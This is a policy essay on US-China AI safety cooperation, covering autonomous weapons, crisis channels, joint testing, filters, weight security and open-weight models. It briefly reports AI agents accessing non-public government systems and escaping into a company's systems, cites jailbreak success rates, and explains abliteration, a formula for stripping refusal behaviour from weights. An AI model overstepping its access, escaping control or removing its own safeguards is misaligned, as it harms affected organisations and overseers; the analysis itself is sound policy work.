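In a battle between ships or aircraft, a few seconds can decide who survives. Suppose a warship first detects low-flying missiles 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, they arrive in about 83 seconds. If the ship's computer can deal with one missile every 5 seconds, it has time to stop 16. If a sailor has to approve each shot and this raises the time to 15 seconds, the ship can stop only 5. Against missiles that fly three times as fast, the ship can stop 5 without the approval step and 1 with it.

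These numbers are invented, but navies have accepted the reasoning for decades. The Phalanx gun, which American warships have carried since 1980, can search for targets, track them and fire on its own once the crew has turned on that mode. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve every shot. China told a United Nations meeting in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but defined them so narrowly that a weapon with an off switch might not count.

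Requiring human approval for every shot would favor the attacker. The attacker chooses when to fire and can take all the time it needs beforehand, while the defender has to react, so slowing both by 10 seconds hurts the defender more. That could make striking first more tempting in a crisis.

Jamming makes requiring human approval an even greater disadvantage. A drone that needs a person's approval cannot attack when an enemy cuts its radio link, and in Ukraine both armies have responded by fitting drones with software that can follow a target over the last stretch of the flight. In a war over Taiwan, American forces would operate thousands of miles from home and depend heavily on satellites, while Chinese forces would be near their own coast and have more ways to communicate. A rule that required a human decision for each target might therefore disadvantage the United States more. The Chinese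 Communist Party is wary of letting junior officers act independently, let alone machines, so centralised approval might suit it anyway. Planners on each side could easily conclude that the rule favoured the other.

Faster military decisions may not always be better. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in Iraq, killing three airmen. The batteries' computers had mistaken the Tornado for an enemy missile, and the soldiers had very little time to check. A force that automates more decisions can make more mistakes of this kind before anyone notices. If two automated forces patrolled close together, each could also react to the other's reactions, and a small clash might grow before either government knew about it. Both countries would benefit from a pause at that point.

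Soldiers were involved when the Patriot batteries fired, but that did not prevent the mistake. Human control is valuable only if people have the time and information to disagree with the machine's output. A rule that guaranteed both would slow responses more than one that merely required somebody to press a button, so it would provoke more relative-gains fear.

The table sorts four possible rules by these considerations. The sorting is a judgement, since how much military advantage a state would give up by following a rule would depend on the weapons and the war.

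| A person must decide | Speed given up | Could a rival check? | Likely relative-gains fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| To launch nuclear weapons | Little, if enough forces can survive an attack | Hardly, but each side wants the rule for itself | Low |
| To start a major conventional operation | Very little, since preparations take days or weeks | Hardly, but each side wants the rule for itself | Low |
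| To attack each target | Seconds or minutes, and the whole attack if jamming cuts the link | Hardly, and each side is tempted to cheat | High |
| To fire each defensive shot | Seconds that may decide whether a ship survives | Hardly, and each side is tempted to cheat | High |

Compliance with the last two rules is hard to see because a software change can switch the same drone from needing human approval to acting alone. Before a war, neither side would know whether the other had an automatic mode ready. A government could keep records of who approved each strike, but showing them to a rival would also reveal how it chooses targets, which is the transparency–security trade-off again. Even if monitoring were perfect, navies would probably refuse to slow their missile defences, partly because countries other than the rival could also attack them.

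### "Nothing to do with competition"

Bessent said the understanding would survive the two countries' struggle for AI supremacy because it had "nothing to do with competition". This is largely right on his narrowest wording. A government does not want a computer to start a war on its behalf, and it gains no advantage over its rival by letting one do so. Neither side falls behind by agreeing to a rule that both would follow anyway.

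The claim holds less well for his broader wordings. In the same interview he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Such a lead has military value partly because a better system can act faster or coordinate more weapons than people can. If human approval became the slowest step, the side with the better AI would lose some of its advantage, and its rival would have a reason to press for stricter approval requirements. American officials could therefore see China's interest in keeping the technology under human control as an attempt to reduce the American advantage, whatever Xi's motives.

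At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, but he also said the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Each position suits the country's circumstances, since broad rules might slow the United States, which leads in AI, and a forum with many members gives China a chance to gather support from countries that also worry about American dominance.

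Trump's opposition does not contradict Bessent's claim, because a government determined to stay ahead can reject rules for its developers and still accept a rule about who starts wars. Bessent made a similar case in a speech about ten days earlier, when he said the two countries should show how to combine competition with responsible leadership, as reported in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). However, that combination is easy to maintain only while the shared rules require little. The understanding would be harder to keep if a commander wanted to let machines choose targets because the other side seemed to be doing so.

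### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American government needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The Soviet ambassador in Washington sent his coded reports by telegram, and a Western Union messenger collected them by bicycle. In June 1963 the two countries agreed to set up a direct link, which became known as the hotline. It used teleprinters rather than telephones so that each side could write in its own language and translate carefully.

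The hotline did not require either state to reveal anything about its forces. It carried only what a leader chose to send, and neither side had to reply. Neither side could cheat, and each had to trust only that messages came from the other government, which technicians could test with routine transmissions.

Leaders first used the hotline in a crisis during the 1967 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, President Johnson told the Soviets that American aircraft were flying to the ship to investigate, so that Soviet commanders would not think the aircraft were joining the war. An AI incident channel would serve a similar purpose. Two days later, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, warned over the hotline that his country might take military action if Israel did not stop fighting, and Johnson moved ships closer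 to Syria. In 1979 President Carter used the hotline to protest at the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and considered the answer a lie. The hotline helped when each side wanted the other to understand what it was doing, but had much less effect when their aims conflicted.

### Rules for ships at sea

American and Soviet warships often followed each other closely in the 1960s, and sometimes collided. The American destroyer *Walker* scraped against two Soviet ships on consecutive days in 1967. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, both navies promised to keep clear of each other's formations, avoid simulated attacks and signal their movements. They also agreed to broadcast warnings, normally three to five days ahead, of activities that would endanger shipping or aircraft. Officers met every year to review complaints.

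These warnings revealed a little about where a navy would be testing weapons, but such areas were already hard to hide. The agreement did not limit the number or quality of ships. Captains could see for themselves whether the other side was complying, so no inspectors were needed. The Soviet Union wanted to fix minimum distances between ships, but the United States refused, partly because this could have hampered its surveillance of the Soviet fleet. The negotiators dropped that proposal, which would have disadvantaged one side more than the other, and signed the rest of the agreement.

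Dangerous encounters became less frequent, and the navies kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. But the agreement could not settle disputes over where ships were allowed to go. In February 1988, two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea because Moscow believed the American ships had no right to sail through its territorial waters.

The United States and China have a similar dispute over American surveillance near China's coast. Their militaries have held talks on safety at sea since 1998, and they agreed on voluntary rules for encounters in 2014. But China objects to the surveillance flights, and a rule for conducting them safely would imply that they were acceptable. Some Chinese analysts also fear that safer encounters would make the Americans bolder. American officials similarly worried that giving Pakistan locks for its nuclear weapons would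 make Pakistan bolder.

### When nobody answers

China has several times left American calls unanswered or cancelled talks during crises. In April 2001, after an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter and landed on Hainan, the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, could not reach senior Chinese officials for about 12 hours. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled several sets of military talks. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

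The two defence ministries had had a direct telephone link since 2008, so poor equipment does not explain these silences. Chinese officials may need instructions from the top before they can say anything, which takes time. Refusing to talk is also a way to show anger or put pressure on the other side. A state that expects to suffer less from a crisis than its rival can use silence to get concessions, so a channel is least dependable during a crisis, when both countries most need it.

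In September the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to the Associated Press's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The AI channel may work better than the military telephone link, because an escaped model is not a deliberate policy that one government wants to protest. But it will probably have the same problems if officials treat it as a reward for good relations.

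### What an AI warning would reveal

The AI channel, like the hotline, lets a government decide what to disclose. It lacks the detailed rules of the agreement on ships, and an AI accident is much harder to see from outside than a collision. EconoTimes notes that the two governments have not said who will staff the channel, which incidents they must report or what either should do after a warning. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (2026), a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, says they must also settle how quickly to report and what happens if one of them doesn't. Shared standards would help settle these questions but would require closer technical cooperation than the channel itself.

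OpenAI said that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered parts of an Australian government health statistics service that were not open to the public. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is an American ally, but if the model had entered a Chinese ministry's computers, officials there might have mistaken the accident for an attack by the American government.

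A warning helps only if the other side believes it, and an attacker could also claim that an attack was an accident. Suppose China thinks a US intrusion is equally likely to be deliberate or accidental. After an accident, the United States would send a message saying so 90 per cent of the time. If caught in a deliberate attack, it would falsely send the same message 60 per cent of the time. A message that arrives after China has discovered the intrusion then raises the probability that it was accidental only from 50 to 60 per cent, since 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.6. But an attacker would rarely reveal an intrusion before it was discovered. If it would do so only 5 per cent of the time, a message that arrives before discovery raises the probability to about 95 per cent.

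Bessent was therefore right to stress prompt warnings, but a prompt warning also reveals more. A rival learns of an accident it might never have noticed, and perhaps of a security flaw it could use elsewhere. The accident may also show how capable an unreleased model is. A government could limit what it reveals by reporting which systems are affected and how to stop the damage, but not how the model works. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggested starting with limited technical exchanges of this kind, but warned that distrust could hinder them. Both sides have less to fear from sending a narrower report, but one that omits too much may not persuade the recipient that the incident was an accident.

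## Joint research, testing and standards for AI safety

A government that warns a rival about an AI accident can choose what to reveal. Scientists from rival countries who study accident prevention together have less control, because a discussion of why a safeguard works can easily turn into a discussion of how the underlying model works. How much is revealed depends on the task, from almost nothing when they agree on the wording of a standard to possibly a great deal when they test a rival's unreleased model.

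### Four risks in four kinds of work

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) compares the risks created by four kinds of joint work.

Joint research might advance AI capabilities everywhere. If two countries improve equally, no gap opens between them, but a leader that could have made a discovery alone loses the advantage it would have gained. The research might also help the rival more, which is the most direct source of relative-gains fear. Joint work might expose secrets outside AI as well. For example, a country cannot estimate how much damage AI hackers could do to its power grid without examining the grid's weaknesses, and a partner in the study would learn them too. A partner might also use its access to do harm, perhaps by hiding a backdoor (a secret means of access) in shared software, though this worry is closer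 to the fear of cheating.

The table shows how Bucknall and colleagues rated each kind of work. They rated nothing above "moderate".

| | Advances everyone's capabilities | Advances a rival's more | Exposes sensitive information | Gives a rival a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification research** | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| **Protocols** | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
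| **Infrastructure** | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| **Evaluations** | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification research develops ways to check claims about AI, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. Checking a claim does not improve the model, and partners can avoid the few mathematical methods that might uncover new abilities. They can also limit the checks to properties that both sides already know about, so neither learns more than the other. Similarly, the Open Skies Treaty let foreign aircraft photograph a country's territory only with sensors of an agreed resolution. Exposing secrets is a greater concern. Designing a monitoring device for chips may require detailed knowledge of the chips, although some proposed devices would work without it. A partner could also build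 in a backdoor that let it fake compliance. Publishing the code and paying people to find flaws would make that harder. Whether states would accept such checks to enforce limits on AI is a separate question.

Protocols are written procedures and best practices, such as a company's plan for what to do if a model becomes dangerous. They mostly record what everyone already knows, so writing them together should not advance the technology or teach one side more than the other. Negotiators can leave out subjects that touch on national security, and the work requires no access to models. Many American and Chinese developers have already published or signed safety commitments, which negotiators can compare.

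Governments and companies use international standards to favour their own industries. Bucknall and colleagues mention telecommunications standards that Chinese companies shaped and China then applied to foreign firms, but they consider this an exception. In Fearon's terms, a dispute over which standard to adopt is usually a bargaining problem.

Infrastructure means shared computers and software for safety research. Researchers could also use these tools to build more powerful models, though they already have many other tools for that. A rival could use the shared system this way too, but its partners might notice because they use the same system. Connecting shared facilities to national ones could reveal how the national ones work. A partner could also tamper with the shared system or use its computers to cause harm.

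A shared computing centre may deserve a higher rating for a rival's gains. The UN's scientific panel on AI estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent (cited in Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). An equal share of a joint centre would therefore increase China's computing power by a larger proportion. Shared testing software raises less concern, and Britain and Singapore already publish theirs.

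Evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves. They measure abilities without adding to them, although a difficult test gives developers a target. But testers want to know the most a model can do, so they look for ways to get better answers from it. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its performance on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products. A rival that learned such a technique from a joint test could use it too. Tests for biological or cyber dangers can also contain secrets. A partner has little chance to do harm if it only shares questions, and more if it can test a model directly, though any harm would probably be noticed.

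Rival states can cooperate more easily on verification research and protocols because they can decide beforehand what each will learn. If they share a computer or a technique for getting more out of a model, neither can control what the other later does with it.

These ratings are reasoned judgements, and Bucknall and colleagues did not weigh the risks of cooperation against its benefits. They also seem to have rated some areas more leniently than others. They gave verification research low risk ratings partly because partners could avoid its riskier topics. Partners could likewise limit evaluations to tests for false or biased answers, but the ratings for evaluations also cover biological and cyber tests. Restricting evaluations to the safer topics would narrow the difference in ratings but leave out the dangers most likely to cross borders. Bucknall and colleagues do not suggest that rivals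 should avoid working together on infrastructure or evaluations.

### When safety research makes models more useful

A capability externality is a gain in an AI system's usefulness or power that is a by-product of safety research. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the first model to give answers that the second rates highly.

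Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) partly to make models do what people want and avoid harmful behaviour. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The RLHF models were also more truthful and produced less toxic text. A government that had shared the method to improve safety would also have helped its rival build a much better product.

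RAND adds that RLHF works with any set of values. A developer can use it to make a model support freedom and equality, or to make it follow the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party.

Safety research can also improve models' capabilities less directly. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, mainly to help people judge whether it is safe to use. RAND notes that their findings have occasionally inspired designs that need less computing power but are no safer. Such designs are especially valuable to Chinese developers because American export controls restrict their access to advanced chips, so the same published discovery could help China more than the United States.

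In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) suggests comparing how much a technique improves safety with how much it improves capability. He argues that Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable. The comparison is sensible, but nobody can yet measure safety or capability that precisely. Greater use could also cancel the benefit, as with nuclear locks. If a technique made an accident 25 per cent less likely each time someone used a model, total accidents would still rise if use grew by more than a third.

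### A filter that speeds up release

A content filter seems to improve only safety, since it does not make the model more intelligent. It is a separate program that screens users' prompts and the model's answers, and blocks exchanges about subjects such as making a pathogen. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026) includes filters among the safeguards that the two countries could discuss without revealing how their models work.

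A filter can still let a developer release a powerful model sooner. In 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help amateurs develop biological weapons, according to the second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Without those safeguards, a cautious company might have delayed its release.

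Suppose users make 10,000 dangerous requests a month and a company will release its model only if fewer than 100 succeed. A filter that blocks 95 per cent lets 500 through, so the company waits for one that blocks 99.5 per cent and lets 50 through. Developing the better filter would take eight months alone but two with a rival's help. With that help, the company gains an extra six months of revenue and experience with users, and its country's armed forces may get access to the model earlier too.

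A company willing to release a model without a good filter would gain little or no time by receiving one, but the public would be safer. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1-0528 model in 2025 with weak safeguards. Knight and Singer cite American government research in which common methods of bypassing safety controls drew harmful responses from DeepSeek's models 94 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for similar American models. The United States therefore risks the least of its lead by sharing filters with the developers that would otherwise be least cautious.

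However, such developers may not use the filter, and it does little for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without it. A more accurate filter may also have commercial value, because current safeguards block many legitimate requests, including some from scientists working on defences against disease.

### Tests that contain secrets

A test for biological danger might assess whether a model could help someone without specialist training make a weapon. Testers choose the steps at which an amateur would probably fail, write questions about them and try to get the best answers the model can give. They may also run an experiment in a secure laboratory. Volunteers with different levels of skill attempt a harmless procedure that resembles a dangerous one, some with the model's help and some using only published information. The difference between the two groups' results indicates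 how much the model helps.

Much of this information would help an attacker. The choice of steps shows which obstacles are hardest to overcome, and the marking scheme contains the answers. The methods for improving the model's answers may work on other models. A rival could learn what an unreleased model can do even from a bare score.

RAND points out that a developer could also use cyber tests to train a model to break into networks. A typical test gives the model a simulated computer network and automatically checks whether the model breaks in, so the developer could run the test thousands of times and reward the attempts that succeed. A simulation that closely copied a real hospital's network would also show an attacker where the hospital was vulnerable.

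Knight and Singer suggest that the two countries share how they run tests but not what the tests contain. Officials could discuss laboratory security, how to organise red teams (groups that try to make a model misbehave), and how to use one model to look for flaws in another. They would withhold their exact prompts and any specialist knowledge of biology or chemistry. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, proposes similar limits and wants American officials to consult AI companies, which know best what a conversation might reveal. Singer also contributed to the analysis by Bucknall and colleagues, so these proposals are not independent.

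Sharing only methods makes results harder to trust. If China reported that a model had failed to give useful help with a pathogen, American officials would not know whether the questions were hard enough or whether the testers had tried hard to get that help. A secure enclave, a part of a computer that neither side can look inside, might solve this. The developer loads its model, the tester loads its questions, and only the score comes out. Bucknall and colleagues mention early demonstrations of such systems that keep test data private. Both countries would still have to trust the hardware, and the developer would have to accept that its rival would see the score.

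Joint testing that gave each side equal access to the other's best models would also reveal more about American technology than about Chinese technology. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so Americans can download and test them without asking, while the most capable American models are mostly closed.

Even companies in the same country find it difficult to arrange joint testing. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. Those models were already on sale, so the companies had much less to hide than two governments testing unreleased models would.

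### A common form for incidents

A common format for incident reports avoids most of these problems. It would define an AI incident and list what a report should include, such as when the incident happened, what kind of system was involved, how much harm resulted and whether the danger continues. It would not require anyone to describe the model's design or the prompts that caused the failure.

Even if the two governments never exchanged reports, each could use the format to collect them from its own companies, and researchers could compare the published totals. Existing databases rely on news articles, so they miss incidents that companies keep private. By early 2025, all three of China's regulations on AI systems required some form of incident reporting, and the United States could learn from these requirements.

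The United States and China could also agree on a format for incident reports before deciding which incidents to report, because a blank form reveals no secrets. Filling it in could reveal some, as could sending a warning through the US-Chinese incident channel.

### How technical the talks should be

RAND prefers discussing non-technical subjects, such as incident reporting, to technical cooperation. It also suggests discussing how to run a government safety institute and where to set "red lines", the points at which a model's abilities or behaviour should cause greater concern. These conversations would let experts get to know each other without revealing the most sensitive details. RAND accepts that China's skilled researchers would eventually discover most of the same techniques, but argues that even a few months' lead could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up.

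Those who favour technical exchange think this caution would leave both countries in more danger. Sheehan observes that even leading scientists do not know how to keep AI safe as it becomes more powerful. He wants each country to improve its own safety practices whatever the other does, and to share some methods for detecting dangerous abilities. If direct exchanges seem too risky, officials could discuss their general approach to testing instead. He also expects the United States to benefit from future Chinese discoveries.

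The talks might also make each side less inclined to race. If officials in either country know nothing about the other's safety work, they will tend to assume that its companies are ignoring safety to move faster. Sheehan does not expect either side to trust the other's promises, but he thinks experts can usually tell whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a risk, because that is hard to fake in a detailed technical conversation.

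*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports a more competitive case for safety talks from former American officials, who say the talks give Washington useful information about China's advances and vulnerabilities. This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives China a reason to say less.

The last official talks before 2026, held in Geneva in 2024, show that both sides need to send the right people. The United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent diplomats who wanted to discuss American controls on chip exports. Singer believes a better conversation is now possible because China has invested more in safety. In 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models and found biological and chemical risks in most of them. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the lab's results resembled his own company's.

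Singer and Sheehan both reject any deal that trades looser US chip controls for Chinese safety measures. Unlike the money in the ozone fund, better chips would make a rival more powerful. If Washington won't offer better chips, China has to find the safety exchange worthwhile in itself.

RAND's distinction between technical and non-technical subjects is of limited use in deciding what rivals can safely work on together. A general red line against models being too helpful to terrorists seeking biological weapons is non-technical, but to apply it, officials have to design a test by deciding which tasks count and how well a model must perform them. Some technical work, such as developing a method for confirming a fact that both sides already know, reveals very little. A better criterion is whether the partners can say beforehand what each will learn. This predictability also makes verification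 research easier to do jointly than evaluations. By that standard, the two countries could safely start with incident-reporting formats and ways of organising red teams, and leave the contents of biological and cyber tests to each side.

### Who has taken part

Chinese and American experts have worked together mostly through international reports and unofficial meetings. Their governments have been less consistent.

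| Activity | From China | From the United States |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2026 | A government nominee and academics | Academics and companies, but no government nominee |
| UN scientific panel, appointed 2026 | Experts | Two experts, although the government voted against the panel |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Scientists | Scientists |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, 2023–2025 | Scientists | Scientists |
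| International network of safety institutes | Nobody | A government institute |
| The network's test of AI agents, 2025 | Nobody | Nobody listed |

The *International AI Safety Report* summarises existing research and makes no policy recommendations. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, including Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The listed reviewers include several American AI companies but no Chinese ones. The United States supported the previous edition but declined to support this one.

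The UN General Assembly appointed its 40-member scientific panel on AI in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations. The panel still has two American members, as IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* shows. Supporting the panel would not have exposed any American secrets, since it assesses scientific evidence and cannot ask anyone to hand over a model. The US vote fits better with the Trump administration's general opposition to global AI regulation than with fear of a rival's gains. A government can therefore stay out of joint work even when it has little reason for that fear.

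*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came from a conference that included researchers from both countries. It divides safety research into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after release. It also identifies "areas of mutual interest", where developers would benefit from sharing information even with competitors.

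Since 2023 the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior scientists, including Yao, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton. The group met in Shanghai in July 2025 and called for international cooperation to keep AI systems under human control, according to IDAIS. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, says other unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts have "continued quietly". Participants in such talks can discuss sensitive ideas without committing their governments, but they cannot promise that anyone will act on those ideas.

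In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) finds it remarkable that official talks had lapsed for more than two years while AI advanced so quickly. In the Chinese version of the article, published by Tsinghua CISS, Xiao argues that the remaining obstacles are more political than technical. Xiao expects the earliest progress on preventing misuse, and suggests a voluntary list of unacceptable uses of AI in cyberspace. The article also cites reports that an OpenAI agent being tested escaped into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that an open Chinese model helped contain it. If the reports are correct, Chinese technology helped contain an American accident without an agreement between the governments, because anyone could use the model.

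Official cooperation on testing has developed mainly among the United States and its partners. A network of safety institutes, founded in 2024, has ten members, including the United States but not China, according to Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026). In a 2025 exercise covering fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information, members tested AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks (Australian Department of Industry, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). The United States is not on UK AISI's list of participants, but an American government centre hosted the network in San Diego that December. The members reached a preliminary consensus on testing that reflected much of the centre's own work, and the centre promised to keep advocating "for U.S. interests" in the network, according to its parent agency, NIST (2026).

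China has begun to build its own arrangements. In July 2026 a Chinese government research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their tests and testing resources, and 29 countries signed an agreement to create a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. With separate arrangements, neither group of countries has to reveal its tests to its main rival. But if the two groups measure danger differently, American officials will find it harder to interpret Chinese safety results, and companies that sell in both markets may have to pass two sets of tests. Each government will then have commercial as well as safety reasons to want other countries to adopt its standard.

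## Keeping dangerous models and chips out of other hands

Governments that will not share their tests can still agree that some people should not have a dangerous AI model. Neither Washington nor Beijing wants terrorists to get help making a pathogen. They agree much less about whether each other's companies and armed forces should have the most capable models, or the chips used to train them. A measure that denies access therefore raises little relative-gains fear if it keeps out only criminals, but many measures also keep out a rival, which raises a great deal.

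### Criminals and terrorists

Developers try to prevent misuse by training models to refuse dangerous requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and closing suspicious accounts. These safeguards put a government at little disadvantage, because a developer can give its own country's armed forces a version without them. They also protect other countries, since infectious diseases cross borders and attackers can use a model from anywhere.

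Suppose five developers in several countries each offer a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, and a user asks each model once. If every model blocks 99 per cent of such requests, the user has about a 5 per cent chance of getting an answer. If one model blocks only half, the chance rises to 52 per cent. Raising the other four to 99.9 per cent would reduce it only to 50 per cent, so the careful developers would protect their own countries more by helping the careless one improve its filters than by improving their own. Ozone depletion was different, because the United States could protect itself substantially by cutting its own emissions.

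Many governments accept this reasoning. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), nine governments and nine companies promised to work on common ways to evaluate models, especially for misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. Britain, France and Japan signed on 9 November, but the United States and China did not. The American companies Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed anyway, while no Chinese company did.

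China has expressed the same worry elsewhere. Its commerce ministry (2026), answering reporters' questions about new export controls, said that AI tools for writing malicious code could endanger "the common security of humanity" if non-state groups obtained them.

Cyberattacks are a harder case than biological weapons. Governments have renounced biological weapons, at least on paper, but the United States and China both hack other countries' computers. Each wants to keep its own AI hacking tools while denying them to criminals, and would rather its rival did not have them either.

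Anthropic faced this problem in April 2026, when it decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their software. Epoch AI, a research organisation, judged in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

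The delay gave defenders about two months to repair their systems before customers could use such a model. Some of the benefit reached China, because repairs to widely used software also protect Chinese users who install the update. But software that only Chinese organisations use is not checked for flaws in this way. Giving those organisations access to the model would have helped them protect their hospitals and banks, and could also have shown Chinese intelligence agencies flaws that Americans had not yet repaired.

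Beijing reacted to Mythos partly as a competitor. The model's abilities worried Chinese officials and prompted Chinese companies to try to develop their own versions, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. The restriction that kept this hacking tool from criminals therefore also gave China a reason to build its own.

Washington then made the purpose of such restrictions less clear. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which it had mostly used against foreign rivals, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to the legal publication Lawfare. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. On 6 July a weekly Shenzhen government trade bulletin (2026) listed the end of the order among foreign trade measures, next to items on sanctions and trade agreements.

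### Protecting model weights from theft

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who steals them can run the model without paying to train it and can remove its safeguards. The weights are also easy to move. At one byte per parameter, a model with 2 trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes, which a thief could copy in about four and a half hours over a connection of 1 gigabit per second.

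Developers can limit how fast data leaves the computers that hold the weights. At 10 megabits per second, the same theft would take more than 18 days, which gives staff much longer to notice. Text answers are tiny compared with the weights, so the computers can still serve users. Developers can also let fewer employees reach the weights, and keep them encrypted except while the model is running.

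A rival's view of such defences should depend on how strong they are. In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND defined five levels of security for model weights, according to the attackers each could stop. The lowest stops amateurs, and the third stops criminal gangs and disloyal employees. The fourth and fifth are meant to stop the intelligence services of leading states, but only the fifth can withstand their highest-priority operations.

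China gains when American developers reach the third level, because a gang with a stolen American model could attack Chinese banks as easily as American ones. It gains much less from the fourth and fifth, because those levels would also stop its own intelligence services. An American official can still defend the highest level on safety grounds, because a state that steals a model may guard it badly and lose it to criminals. A Chinese official can answer that the level's main effect is to preserve the American lead. Both descriptions are accurate, and the engineering work is the same whichever purpose the government has in mind.

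As with the coded locks on nuclear weapons, much of the security for model weights consists of general methods that an expert can explain in public without describing any particular model. But the United States has a reason not to want Chinese laboratories to be too secure. Spying is one way to check whether a rival is keeping an agreement, and strong protection against theft would also help a government hide cheating.

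Good security also benefits the leader more, because the leader has more worth stealing. Even with good security, a rival company can train its own model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation, or hire the people who built the better model. China worries about such losses too. The company behind Manus, an AI agent built in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and the American company Meta agreed to buy it that December for at least $2 billion. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong, 2026), a magazine article on China's export controls, recounts that Chinese regulators prohibited the deal in April 2026 and that Manus announced in August that it would stay independent.

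### Models that anyone can download

Theft does not matter for an open-weight model, because its developer has already published the weights. The developer cannot recall them, and users can remove the safeguards cheaply. In one technique, known as abliteration, a user gives the model many harmful and harmless requests and records the activity inside it. The average difference between the two sets gives a direction, r, that is closely linked to refusing. The user then removes that direction from each relevant table of weights, W:

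W′ = W − r(rᵀW)

Here r has length 1, and rᵀW is the part of the table's output that points along r. The method needs no retraining, and the altered model refuses much less but otherwise works about as well as before.

The companies that signed the Paris Declaration acknowledged the danger of abliteration, but also the importance of preserving open weights' benefits for research, innovation and safety. They did not promise to withhold any model, which is understandable because the signatories included Mistral AI and Hugging Face, whose businesses depend on open models.

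A limit on open weights would hurt China more than the United States, because China's leading developers publish models that their American competitors would keep closed. Rong discusses four of the strongest Chinese models in relation to China's draft export controls, which would restrict models that have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's ten most capable. The draft exempts technology that developers have already made public.

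| Model | Developer | Parameters | Weights | Effect of China's draft controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | Over 2 trillion | Open version available | Little, for the open version |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | Over 2 trillion | Open version available | Little, for the open version |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | Published in full | Little, despite its top-ten ranking |
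| ERNIE 5.0 | Baidu | Over 2 trillion | Closed | Restricted |

An international ban on publishing weights at this level would affect three of the four. American companies also publish some models but earn most of their money from closed ones.

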